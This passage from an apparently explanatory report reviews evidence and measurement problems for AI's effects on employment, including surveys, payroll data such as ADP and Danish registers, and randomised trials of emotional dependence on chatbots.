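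These answers are good evidence that AI had no large effect at most of these firms by then, but they can't rule out small effects. If AI reduces employment by 1% at firms with 50 staff, each loses half a job on average. An executive there would struggle to distinguish that from ordinary turnover, even though a 1% fall across the economy would be substantial.

The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%. Yotzov and colleagues calculate that the cut in employment would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. Employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed employees only in the United States, so part of the gap may reflect a difference between countries.

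Executives decide how many people to hire, which is a reason to trust their forecast over the employees'. But people who do a job every day may know better which parts of it AI can't handle. Researchers could find out who was right by checking the same firms' payrolls in three years. Executives' own accounts of what happened would be unreliable, because a 0.7% fall is about a third of a job at a firm of 50, and many executives might again report no impact.

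### Linking opinions to usage

Anthropic launched its Economic Index Survey in April 2026. It invited a random sample of Claude users and linked each respondent's answers to logs of up to 20 of their sessions from mid-May to early June. After excluding anyone with fewer than five sessions, it had about 9,700 respondents.

The linked data showed, as neither source could have alone, that people who handed over whole tasks to Claude more often were more optimistic about what AI would do to their pay, job security and chances of finding another job. The obvious explanation is that enthusiasts delegate more, and Anthropic couldn't rule this out. But the pattern hardly changed when Anthropic accounted for how long people had used Claude, a rough measure of enthusiasm.

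The survey also helps check whether users' jobs can be inferred from their chats. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of Claude sessions matched management tasks. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for other kinds of work. Managers may also have been more willing to take the survey, but the gap still supports the criticism that a chat's category is a poor guide to the user's job.

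Linking the records does not make the respondents representative. About 30% worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Excluding infrequent users also removed many people who may have tried Claude and found it useless. The linked records cover only Claude, so a respondent who spent every evening with a companion app could appear to use AI only for spreadsheets.

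### Errors in what people report

Recall is a particular problem when people report time saved, because they have to remember what they did with AI and estimate how long it would have taken without it. Lazer and colleagues found that 9% of workers say AI saves them at least eight hours a week, and that this group accounts for more than half of all reported hours saved. If this group reported twice its true savings and everyone else was accurate, the reported total would be at least a third too high. Anthropic could measure one part of the recall problem by asking linked respondents how often they used Claude last week and comparing their answers with the logs.

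A diary requires people to remember less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) plans to add AI questions to the American Time Use Survey, which asks people how they spent one 24-hour period. The new questions would run for two years from January 2027 and cover whether people use AI and for which tasks, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026). The Bureau was still seeking clearance for the questions when it asked for comments in July 2026.

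Comparing the diaries of users and non-users could help detect whether the hypothetical chatbot reduces conversation by three minutes a day, because respondents wouldn't have to notice the change themselves. But the time people spend talking on a single day varies more than their usual daily average. If the standard deviation of talking time were 60 minutes instead of 30, the comparison would need about 6,300 people in each group, four times as many. And because each respondent completes only one diary, researchers still couldn't tell whether the users had always talked less.

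People also tailor their answers to what they think others approve of, which survey researchers call *social desirability bias*. Allen suggests that this bias may have changed direction for AI use at work. When chatbots first became popular, many companies worried about security, so staff had a reason to hide their use. Now senior leaders may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI. If 30% of staff used AI throughout, but only half of them admitted it at first and all of them admit it now, a survey would show use doubling. People who rely on AI emotionally probably still feel pressure not to say so.

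Some people use AI without knowing it. A shopkeeper who doesn't know that their accounting software uses machine learning to flag unusual payments would answer no to the Census question. Only people who realise they are unsure would choose "do not know". Asking about specific functions, such as whether the software flags unusual payments, would identify more of these users, but researchers would have to keep the list of functions up to date. The household survey has a similar weakness because one adult answers for everybody, and a parent may not know that a teenager talks to a chatbot.

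People who drop out of a panel can create a false trend. Suppose 100 of a panel's 1,000 members depend on a chatbot. By the second round, nobody's dependence has changed, but half of the dependent people and a tenth of the others have stopped answering. That leaves 50 dependent people out of 860, so dependence seems to have fallen from 10% to 5.8%. Comparing only the people who answered both times removes the false decline, but it gives 5.8% for both rounds when the true figure is 10%. It also misses anyone who dropped out because their dependence got worse.

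Dropout affects surveys of firms too. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) explains that firms that report going out of business leave the sample and are not replaced until the next year. The survey would therefore lose a translation agency that closed because of AI. The sample used until July 2026 also came from the 2023 business register, so it left out firms founded since then. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more.

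People's misjudgement of their own skill or dependence is the hardest error to correct. In Anthropic's survey, 68% of respondents said they learn more with AI and 57% said AI had made their skills more valuable. Heavy delegators were as likely as anyone else to say they learn more. Anthropic acknowledges that skills can erode even while a person feels they are learning and the market pays more for them. A programmer who always has Claude available can't base an answer on recent experience of working without it. Testing people without AI would be more informative than asking them another survey question.

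### How many people a survey needs

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. In a survey of 5,000 users, that rate would produce 7 or 8 cases on average. By chance alone, the count would usually fall between 3 and 13, giving estimates from 0.06% to 0.26%. A researcher who found 5 cases one year and 10 the next couldn't conclude that the problem had doubled.

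The sample needed in each round of a repeated cross-section, for an 80% chance of detecting a change at the 5% significance level, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates before and after. For a doubling from 0.15% to 0.30%, this comes to 7.84 × 0.00449 / 0.0015², or about 15,600 people per round.

That assumes everyone answers correctly. If one person in 1,000 ticks the wrong box, a survey of 5,000 people will contain 5 false cases, nearly as many as the real ones. The measured rates become about 0.25% and 0.40%, and the sample needed to detect the same increase rises to about 22,600.

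Surveys also depend on enough people answering. Response rates for all of the Census Bureau's household surveys have been falling for years, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026). The response rate for the Current Population Survey, which provides the US unemployment rate, fell from over 90% to under 70% in 15 years, according to *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A change of 0.18 percentage points in unemployment now takes two months of data to reach statistical significance, up from one month twenty years ago. At a response rate of 68%, a survey needs to approach about 23,000 people to get 15,600 answers.

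Inviting more people to take part restores the survey's precision but does not correct the bias that arises when those who refuse differ from those who answer. If 40% of those who answer use AI and 60% of those who refuse do, the survey's figure is 1.6 points too low when 92% respond and 6.4 points too low when 68% do. The Bureau hopes to reach more people with an online questionnaire, but people may answer differently online than they would to an interviewer. It therefore proposes to run the old and new versions side by side for about 18 months, an overlap the Census Bureau did not have when it reworded its AI question. The whole plan would cost about $60 million a year.

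A panel can detect the same doubling with fewer people, because researchers can see who changed. If everyone who had the condition at the start still has it and another 0.15% develop it, about 5,200 people answering both times would be enough. If half of the original cases recover and new ones bring the total to 0.30%, researchers need about 10,500. They must also recruit extra people at the start to allow for dropout, and the people they most need to keep may be the most likely to leave.

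## Labour statistics and the problem of attribution

Economists study how AI affects employment using payroll records, household surveys, job adverts and claims for unemployment benefit. Employers need payroll records to pay their staff, so these records don't depend on people agreeing to answer questions, as surveys do. Most of the four sources don't record who uses AI, so economists usually compare occupations with high and low scores for exposure to AI, and then have to work out whether AI or something else explains the difference.

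### What the records contain

Suppose an accountancy firm gives some of its work to AI, hires nine graduates instead of ten, and lays off a bookkeeper.

| Source | What it covers | The graduate the firm doesn't hire | The bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | Pay, age, job title and employer of people in work | No record | A record that stops |
| Household surveys | Whether people have a job or want one, and their occupation | Unemployed with no previous occupation, or working in a café | An unemployed bookkeeper |
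| Job adverts | Vacancies that employers post | One advert fewer, at most | Nothing |
| Unemployment insurance claims | People who lost a job and applied for benefits | Usually nothing | A claim |

A graduate who isn't hired is much easier to miss than a bookkeeper who is laid off, and recent evidence suggests that more of AI's effect may fall on people like the graduate. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that US unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022 because people are taking longer to find work, not because they are leaving jobs faster. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) also suggests that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment. A tool like the one described in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026), which uses the state's unemployment insurance claims,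 could detect a wave of layoffs early but not a firm that stops recruiting.

Household surveys normally classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't count towards any occupation's unemployment rate. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, avoids this problem by grouping graduates by the subject they studied. Among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

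In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national household survey and found that unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. Nor did it rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people who hadn't been to college. Counting people who said they wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly either.

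Both results could be right. If a fifth of graduates studied the most exposed subjects and employment among that fifth fell by 5 percentage points, employment among all graduates would fall by only one point. Unemployment would rise by less than that if some of the graduates without jobs went back to university. A household survey contains few recent graduates, so it could easily miss a change of that size.

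### How fast the mix of occupations is changing

Another approach is to check whether people's occupations are changing unusually fast. The *dissimilarity index* compares the mix of occupations at two dates:

D = ½ × Σ |share of occupation i now − share of occupation i at the start|

Suppose three occupations start with 50%, 30% and 20% of workers and end with 46%, 31% and 23%. The absolute changes are 4, 1 and 3 percentage points, which add up to 8. The index is half of that, 4, because a worker who changes occupation lowers one share and raises another. This means that at least 4% of workers would have to change occupation to turn the first mix into the second.

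The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, has tracked the index since 2025 using data from the Current Population Survey, according to Friedman's *AI and jobs*. Its first report, summarised in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found a broadly stable labour market. The update of 14 October 2026 again found that shifts in the mix of occupations had not clearly tracked AI's arrival, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). It also found no connection between the Budget Lab's measures of AI use and employment or unemployment.

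According to a research review published by Brookings, over roughly three years the mix of occupations changed about as fast as it did after 1984, when computers were spreading through offices, and after 1996, at the start of the commercial internet. The pace of change has not increased since ChatGPT came out. This is good evidence against a sudden, massive reshuffling of the workforce, but weaker evidence that AI will have little effect, because computers and the internet eventually transformed many occupations.

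The index can also stay still while a lot changes:

- If AI eliminated a tenth of the jobs in every occupation, every share would stay the same and the index would be zero.
- If an occupation has 100 workers, ten of them under 26, and replaces five of the young ones with older people, half of the young workers' jobs have gone but the index hasn't moved.
- If a paralegal stops drafting contracts and starts checking contracts that AI has drafted, the job is very different but the occupation is the same.

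Random sampling error, however, pushes the index up, because taking absolute values prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling. Two random samples of 60,000 workers each, spread evenly over 400 occupations, would typically differ by about 4.6 points even if nothing had changed. Averaging several months of data reduces this noise. Comparing the index with earlier periods also helps if the samples were similar in size.

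### The gap in the ADP payroll data

To find losses confined to young workers, economists need data on many workers of each age in each occupation. ADP, which runs payrolls for more than 26 million workers at US firms, has such data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a subset of ADP's client firms. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and a major revision with data to June 2026 followed in August 2026.

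They divided occupations into five groups by exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each task is to automation by a language model. They found no sign of economy-wide job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

The picture was different for workers aged 22 to 25:

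| Occupations | Share of the age group's jobs in November 2022 | Change in employment by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 57% | −11% |
| Three least exposed groups | 43% | +10% |
| All | 100% | −2% |

If the exposed jobs had also grown by 10%, there would be 110 of them for every 100 in 2022. There are 89, which is 19% fewer. The revision's headline figure is this 19% gap, which is easy to misread as the fall in employment. Employment in the exposed jobs fell by 11%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap between more and less exposed occupations.

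The gap has been growing, but more slowly than it might appear from the successive versions. Earlier versions reported 13% and then 16%, both from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. The new figure of 19% comes from the simpler calculation above, which would have given 15% in July 2025.

Reduced hiring accounts for the gap. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay grew at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations, but it excludes bonuses and shares, which make up more of people's pay in the most exposed occupations.

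Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by the share of their Claude use that Anthropic labels as automation or augmentation. Among 22–25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automation. This effect shrank steadily with age. Among workers aged 41 to 49, growth was about 2.4 percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation of augmentation. They regard this as their most direct evidence of how AI might be causing the gap. The comparison is suggestive, but Anthropic's labels don't show whether AI replaced anyone.

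### From the gap to "AI removed these jobs"

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the gap but do not present it as an estimate of AI's effect. An economist would need several further assumptions to conclude that AI removed the missing jobs.

If the gap is economy-wide, it should also appear outside ADP's sample, which has a larger share of large firms and of people in exposed occupations than the economy as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked it against the American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024. The table shows employment growth among 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed group of occupations minus growth in the least exposed group, in percentage points.

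| Sector | ADP | National survey (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 | −2.2 (−5.5 to +1.1) |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 (−35.3 to −7.2) |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 (+10.4 to +38.6) |

In white-collar services, the ADP data and the national survey agree closely, but across all sectors the gap in the national survey is a sixth of the gap in the ADP data and could be zero. Part of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. Counting respondents without weights roughly doubles the national gap, to −4.7, which is still far smaller than ADP's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the direction of the gap is consistent but its size may be specific to their sample.

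Comparing exposed with less exposed occupations also assumes that both would have followed the same path without AI, and before 2022 they clearly didn't. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30, of which roughly 13 only undid the pandemic boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped at the old level, whereas the decline reached that level in late 2022 and continued for another 17 points. The decline could have overshot, since a firm that hired too many juniors in 2021 might need fewer for some time afterwards. But it is hard to believe that this alone would still be widening the gap in 2026.

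Accounting for education weakens the claim more. In the regressions for firms observed since 2018, employment of 22–25-year-olds grew 18 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference fell to 9 points. In the larger set of firms observed since 2021, it fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant.

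The smaller figure is better if something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, hurt graduates' prospects. But AI may hurt graduates because it is good at what universities teach, in which case accounting for education removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. These explanations are hard to separate with the existing data, because none of the occupations least exposed to AI has more than 35% graduates. Researchers would need many pairs of occupations with similar shares of graduates but very different exposure to AI.

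#### Interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, attribute the fall in vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI to rising interest rates. They are economists at Google, which has an interest in whether the public blames AI for job losses, but their argument is based on data that others can examine. Using 238 million online job adverts, they found that vacancies in these occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates that March. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with under 2% of workers in the least exposed occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these sectors especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

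They also point out that a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest age group even if it applies equally to every age. Imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at each age from 22 to 65. If nobody joins for a year, there are no 22-year-olds left, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues age into it. A general hiring slowdown would therefore look like a decline specific to entry-level jobs. Consistent with this, they found that adverts for junior positions in exposed occupations had not fallen more than adverts for senior ones.

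*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 reply by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used an existing estimate of how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. On average, the occupations most exposed to AI were less sensitive. Construction, for example, depends heavily on interest rates but has little exposure to AI. The gap also appeared both in rate-sensitive occupations and in those that aren't. In the August revision, accounting for interest rates changed the 18-point difference by only a tenth of a point.

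This reply is strong but incomplete. The sensitivity estimates use pre-2020 data, mainly reflect goods-producing industries, and don't distinguish young workers from older ones, so they might miss a software company that stopped hiring juniors when borrowing became expensive. But the gap is almost as large after excluding technology firms or computer occupations, where the borrowing-cost explanation should apply best.

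Brynjolfsson and colleagues also argue that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The ageing example makes this less persuasive. Suppose everyone joins the imaginary occupation at 22, and annual hiring permanently falls by 20%. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 5% after one year, 10% after two, 15% after three and 20% after four, although firms cut hiring only once. A gap that grows for three and a half years doesn't prove that its cause is getting stronger. But something would still have to keep hiring low, and high interest rates become a less convincing explanation as they fall.

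Job adverts aren't a perfect guide to hiring either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI leads employers to post more adverts for jobs they are less committed to filling. If this happens more with junior positions, adverts would understate the fall in junior hiring.

#### Timing

For AI to have caused the decline, firms must also have been using it, or at least expecting to use it, when they cut hiring. Iscenko and Curto Millet note that almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. ChatGPT Enterprise, which had the security guarantees that large companies wanted, came out that August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of companies with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The Bureau's question did not cover AI used in other parts of the business,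 but it is still hard to see how so few users could have caused so fast a decline.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly conceded this point in February. When they compared more and less exposed young workers within the same firm, so that anything affecting the whole firm cancelled out, the decline became noticeable only in 2024. They said other factors were probably behind at least some of the earlier decline. A start in 2024 fits the spread of AI at work much better than an earlier one.

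After Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations, their within-firm estimates still pointed in the same direction but depended more on choices such as which sizes of firm to include. The 19% figure is less sensitive to such choices, but it includes the early decline that AI probably doesn't explain.

Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the most Claude use relative to the size of their workforce, and fell least in the states with the least use. One would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but states with many Claude users probably also have many technology companies, which hired too many people during the pandemic.

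AI can affect employment at a firm before anyone there uses it, for example if executives stop hiring trainees because they expect AI to do the work soon. A study that classifies firms by their AI use would wrongly count such a firm as unaffected.

### Moved jobs and missing jobs

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap is a relative effect and would not show how many jobs AI removed. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample in November 2022, 57 were in the more exposed occupations and 43 in the less exposed ones. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47. Two very different histories fit these figures:

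| | More exposed jobs without AI | Less exposed jobs without AI | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI removed jobs | 63 | 47 | Removed 12 jobs |
| AI moved workers | 56 | 42 | Moved 5 workers and removed no jobs |

In the first row, we assume that exposed jobs would have grown by 10% without AI, like the others, and that AI had no effect on less exposed jobs. In the second, AI moves young people into less exposed jobs, so someone who would have become a junior programmer might become a dental assistant. The measured gap is 19% in both rows. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note that some young workers may have moved to firms outside the sample.

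Comparing occupations also cancels out any effect AI has on all of them equally. Suppose AI changes employment in each occupation by γ + βE, where E is exposure, β is the effect of exposure, and γ is an effect common to every occupation, for example because AI makes goods cheaper and people spend the savings. The difference between occupations with exposures of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.6β, which does not depend on γ. If β is −10%, employment in the more exposed occupation falls 6 points relative to the other. At an average exposure of 0.5, the total effect is γ − 5%, so AI reduces employment by 3% if γ is 2% and raises it by 3% if γ is 8%. More data on the same occupations would make the 6-point estimate more precise but would not help estimate γ.

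AI could widen the employment gap between more and less exposed occupations without removing any exposed jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), describes a surge of investment in data centres. If building them creates jobs for young electricians, employment in less exposed occupations rises and programmers fall further behind.

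Carollo and colleagues judge that AI's effects on the labour market "so far appear small and somewhat mixed". They see some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but expect most of the change to come later. They finished most of the analysis in June 2026, before the revised ADP results came out, and their views are their own, not the Federal Reserve's.

The new ADP figures are compatible with that judgement. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold less than 10% of the jobs in the sample, so even if AI removed 12% of their jobs, the loss would be less than 1.2% of all jobs. A loss of that size would be serious for those affected but would barely show in national employment figures. Staff at the regional Federal Reserve banks have put more emphasis on the workers who lose out. *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith 2026, Dallas Fed) concludes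 that generative AI appears to have reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

### Denmark's linked records

Researchers in Denmark can link survey answers about AI to official records of employment and pay, so they do not have to use exposure scores as a stand-in for AI use. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to survey workers in 11 highly exposed occupations. Their latest round, in late 2024, reached 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces.

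Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours for individual workers or whole workplaces, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. An earlier account of the project, *Large language models small labor market effects*, reports the same for early-career jobs and for people who used chatbots intensively. But employers had created new tasks, such as checking AI's output and integrating it with other systems, and some AI users had moved into better-paid occupations, though too few to affect average earnings. Payroll data and the dissimilarity index would not show this change in tasks.

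More recent Danish data do show an effect on hiring. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) identified firms that first used AI in 2023 and followed them in a monthly register of all wage payments. Since firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and to have more workers in exposed occupations, they compared each firm's employment with its own earlier trend. Relative to firms that hadn't adopted AI, adopters' employment was 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. As in the ADP data, the gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and wages were unaffected. Employment was 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below in others.

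The two Danish studies don't necessarily conflict. Humlum and Vestergaard's results stop in late 2024, little more than a year after many of the firms in the central bank's study adopted AI, and the gap at those firms was still growing a year later. The studies also cover different workplaces and define AI use differently.

The 11% shortfall in the central bank's result doesn't mean that 11% of jobs were lost. A firm on course to grow from 100 workers to 121 in two years that reaches only 110 is 9% behind, but it has still grown. Firms may also adopt AI at the end of a growth spurt, when their employment would have levelled off anyway. That alone would not explain why exposed occupations fall so much further behind than others in the same firms, so the result is more convincing than a simple comparison of adopters with other firms.

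Only adopters with fewer than 100 full-time workers fell behind. This fits poorly with the American evidence, because the ADP sample contains mostly larger firms. AI might affect firms differently in the two countries, or something other than AI adoption might explain much of the ADP gap.

The Danish study also shows how far an exposure comparison can mislead. Employment fell in industries highly exposed to AI, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the fall to firms adopting AI. An economist with exposure scores but no data on AI use might have attributed the whole fall to AI. The rest could still include indirect effects of AI, such as customers using it themselves instead of paying a firm.

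Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI, but this has hardly changed total employment in Denmark. Signe Krogstrup, one of the central bank's governors, takes this to mean that workers who would otherwise have joined those firms found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). If she is right, AI adoption in Denmark has so far redirected workers more than it has reduced the number of jobs.

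### What better data would need

The United States has most of the kinds of data that Danish researchers used, but different organisations hold them. ADP records people's ages, job titles and pay, but it gives researchers anonymised firm records, so they can't link these to information about which firms use AI. The Census Bureau asks firms about AI, but its main business survey doesn't record the ages and occupations of their staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the ideal source would frequently record the age and occupation of everyone in employment.

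Researchers would also need to record AI use in more detail than a yes or no. A firm that started using AI to write adverts in 2023 and to answer customers in 2025 has two adoption dates, and only the second should matter for its call centre staff. Researchers would need to know which jobs each firm uses AI for and since when, and to link this information to monthly employment records. They would also have to include people who have never had a job, perhaps by linking university records to later earnings.

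Proposals for better American data include the AI DATA and AWARE bills. Either bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027. The Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to ask about AI in its time-use survey, which would help show who uses AI and for what, but the survey is too small to follow young workers in particular occupations.

Linked records would not explain why some firms adopt AI and others don't. A company that expects sales to fall might buy AI tools to save money and also hire fewer people, without the tools causing the drop in hiring. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026), a study of 41 countries, addresses a different part of the problem. It distinguishes between two effects on a firm's hiring: AI makes the firm more productive, which may lead it to want more workers of every kind, and AI takes over particular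 workers' tasks. This distinction helps explain how a single firm can hire more salespeople and fewer analysts after adopting AI. To find AI's effect on total employment, researchers would also have to include competitors that lost business to the firm and new companies that AI made possible.

Random assignment would address the problem of firms choosing whether to adopt AI. If a supplier with a waiting list gave a random half of the firms access immediately and the rest access a year later, researchers could compare the two groups' payrolls without worrying that keener firms had adopted first. But they would measure only the effect of a year's head start, and if the early firms took customers from the late ones, the comparison would again count jobs that had moved between firms as jobs lost.

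## What would show that people have become dependent

To find out whether firms have come to depend on AI, researchers have to see what happens when those firms lose it. Giving firms AI at random would only show what they gain from it. *Dependence* is reliance that leaves a person or institution worse off, or less able to cope, without the AI system. It takes several forms and is easy to confuse with heavy use or with sensible trust in a tool that works.

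| | What it means | What happens without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Someone uses AI a lot | Anything from nothing to a crisis |
| Justified reliance | Someone trusts AI with a task it does well | Possibly just slower or more expensive work |
| Emotional dependence | Someone needs a chatbot to feel all right | Lasting distress, or more loneliness than before they started |
| Loss of skill | Someone has got worse at a task, or never learned it, because AI does it | Worse work than if they had never used AI |
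| Institutional dependence | An organisation has arranged its staff and procedures around AI | Work stops or becomes unsafe, even if individual staff have kept their skills |

### Three hard cases

Losing any useful tool leaves people worse off than they were with it, so the definition of dependence should also compare them with people who have kept practising without it. Suppose a ship's navigator takes one minute to find the ship's position with GPS, and 25 minutes with a chart and compass when the signal fails. A colleague who practises the old method every week needs ten. Losing GPS adds 24 minutes to the navigator's task, but nine of those are the benefit of GPS, which the colleague loses too. The other 15 come from lack of practice, and only they are evidence of dependence.

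The navigator's reliance may still be justified. In mid-ocean, 15 minutes hardly matter, but in a narrow strait where someone is jamming the signal, the ship could run aground in that time. Whether dependence is worth accepting depends on how often the tool fails and what happens when it does.

Suppose a lonely person talks to a chatbot every evening and feels better afterwards. If the chatbot disappeared, they might become as lonely as they were before they started using it, which would mean it had been helping. They might become lonelier than that, because they had let friendships lapse. Or they might ring their sister and end up less lonely, in which case the chatbot had been doing harm without making them dependent. The company's records would look the same in all three cases. Feeling better also doesn't rule out dependence. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified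 "satisfied dependents", chatbot users who were less lonely but scored higher on problematic use.

Testing individual doctors can give the wrong answer about whether a hospital depends on AI. If most of a hospital's staff no longer practise a task unaided, they have probably lost skill, but the hospital may still cope with an AI outage if it keeps a few people in practice. Another hospital's doctors might all pass the test, yet the hospital might be unable to function without AI because it has halved the number of doctors.

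To establish that people have become dependent on AI, researchers need to follow the same people over time, assign AI or its removal at random, test people unaided, or study outages and bans. Hours of use are not enough, because a navigator who uses GPS all day but practises navigating without it every week is less dependent than one who uses it once a month and knows no other method. Usage data can still help researchers decide whom to study.

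### Trials of emotional dependence

In the best-known trial, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. A questionnaire measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, based on distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. Of the 2,539 people who joined, 981 finished, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025).

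In a month-long trial by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, so those who were becoming attached may have talked more because of it. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

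The random assignment does allow a comparison of the versions. Among people who spent the same amount of time chatting, those with either voice were less dependent than those with text, although this advantage faded at higher levels of use. Even this is hard to interpret, because the voices also made people talk for longer, with an average of 6.2 minutes a day for the engaging voice and 4.4 for text. Someone who types to a chatbot for ten minutes a day may be unusually keen on it, while someone who talks to it for ten may be fairly typical, so comparing the two brings back some of the selection that randomisation had removed. The first measurement of dependence also came a week into the trial, too late to catch any attachment that formed in the first few days.

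In the other half of the project, Phang and colleagues studied people who already used ChatGPT's voice mode. They received 4,076 survey responses and, for about 400 users, compared the answers with classifier labels on their conversations. Users who called ChatGPT a friend were more likely to have conversations with signs of loneliness or dependence. This is evidence that the classifiers and the survey measure something related, though both could miss people who don't recognise or mention their dependence.

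Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 very heavy users for up to three months. For most of the emotional signs they tracked, most users changed little, but some small groups showed the sign more often over time and others less often. Without information about the users' lives, they could not tell whether ChatGPT caused the increases.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised the chatbot's warmth more precisely. They altered the internal calculations of an openly available model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

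At first, the friendlier versions were 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to four points by the twentieth session. Their users were also about six points sadder when conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future. At the end of the month, they were no better off emotionally or socially than users of the colder versions. Moderately friendly versions produced more attachment than the friendliest one.

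Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants showed signs of developing dependency, meaning they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. But about a quarter of people would fit this pattern by chance if wanting and liking each drifted up or down at random, so the comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. Friendly versions of the chatbot produced about one extra case for every 23 users, and friendly versions combined with emotional conversations produced one for every 11.

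At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of a separate group that had talked to it only once. This measures behavior rather than self-reported feelings, but it is still an ambiguous sign of attachment. Some people may just be polite, and goodbyes were also common among users of the coldest version, 16% of whom felt worse afterwards.

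A habit can also form without any emotional need. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which researchers assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

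### Following people for longer, and taking AI away

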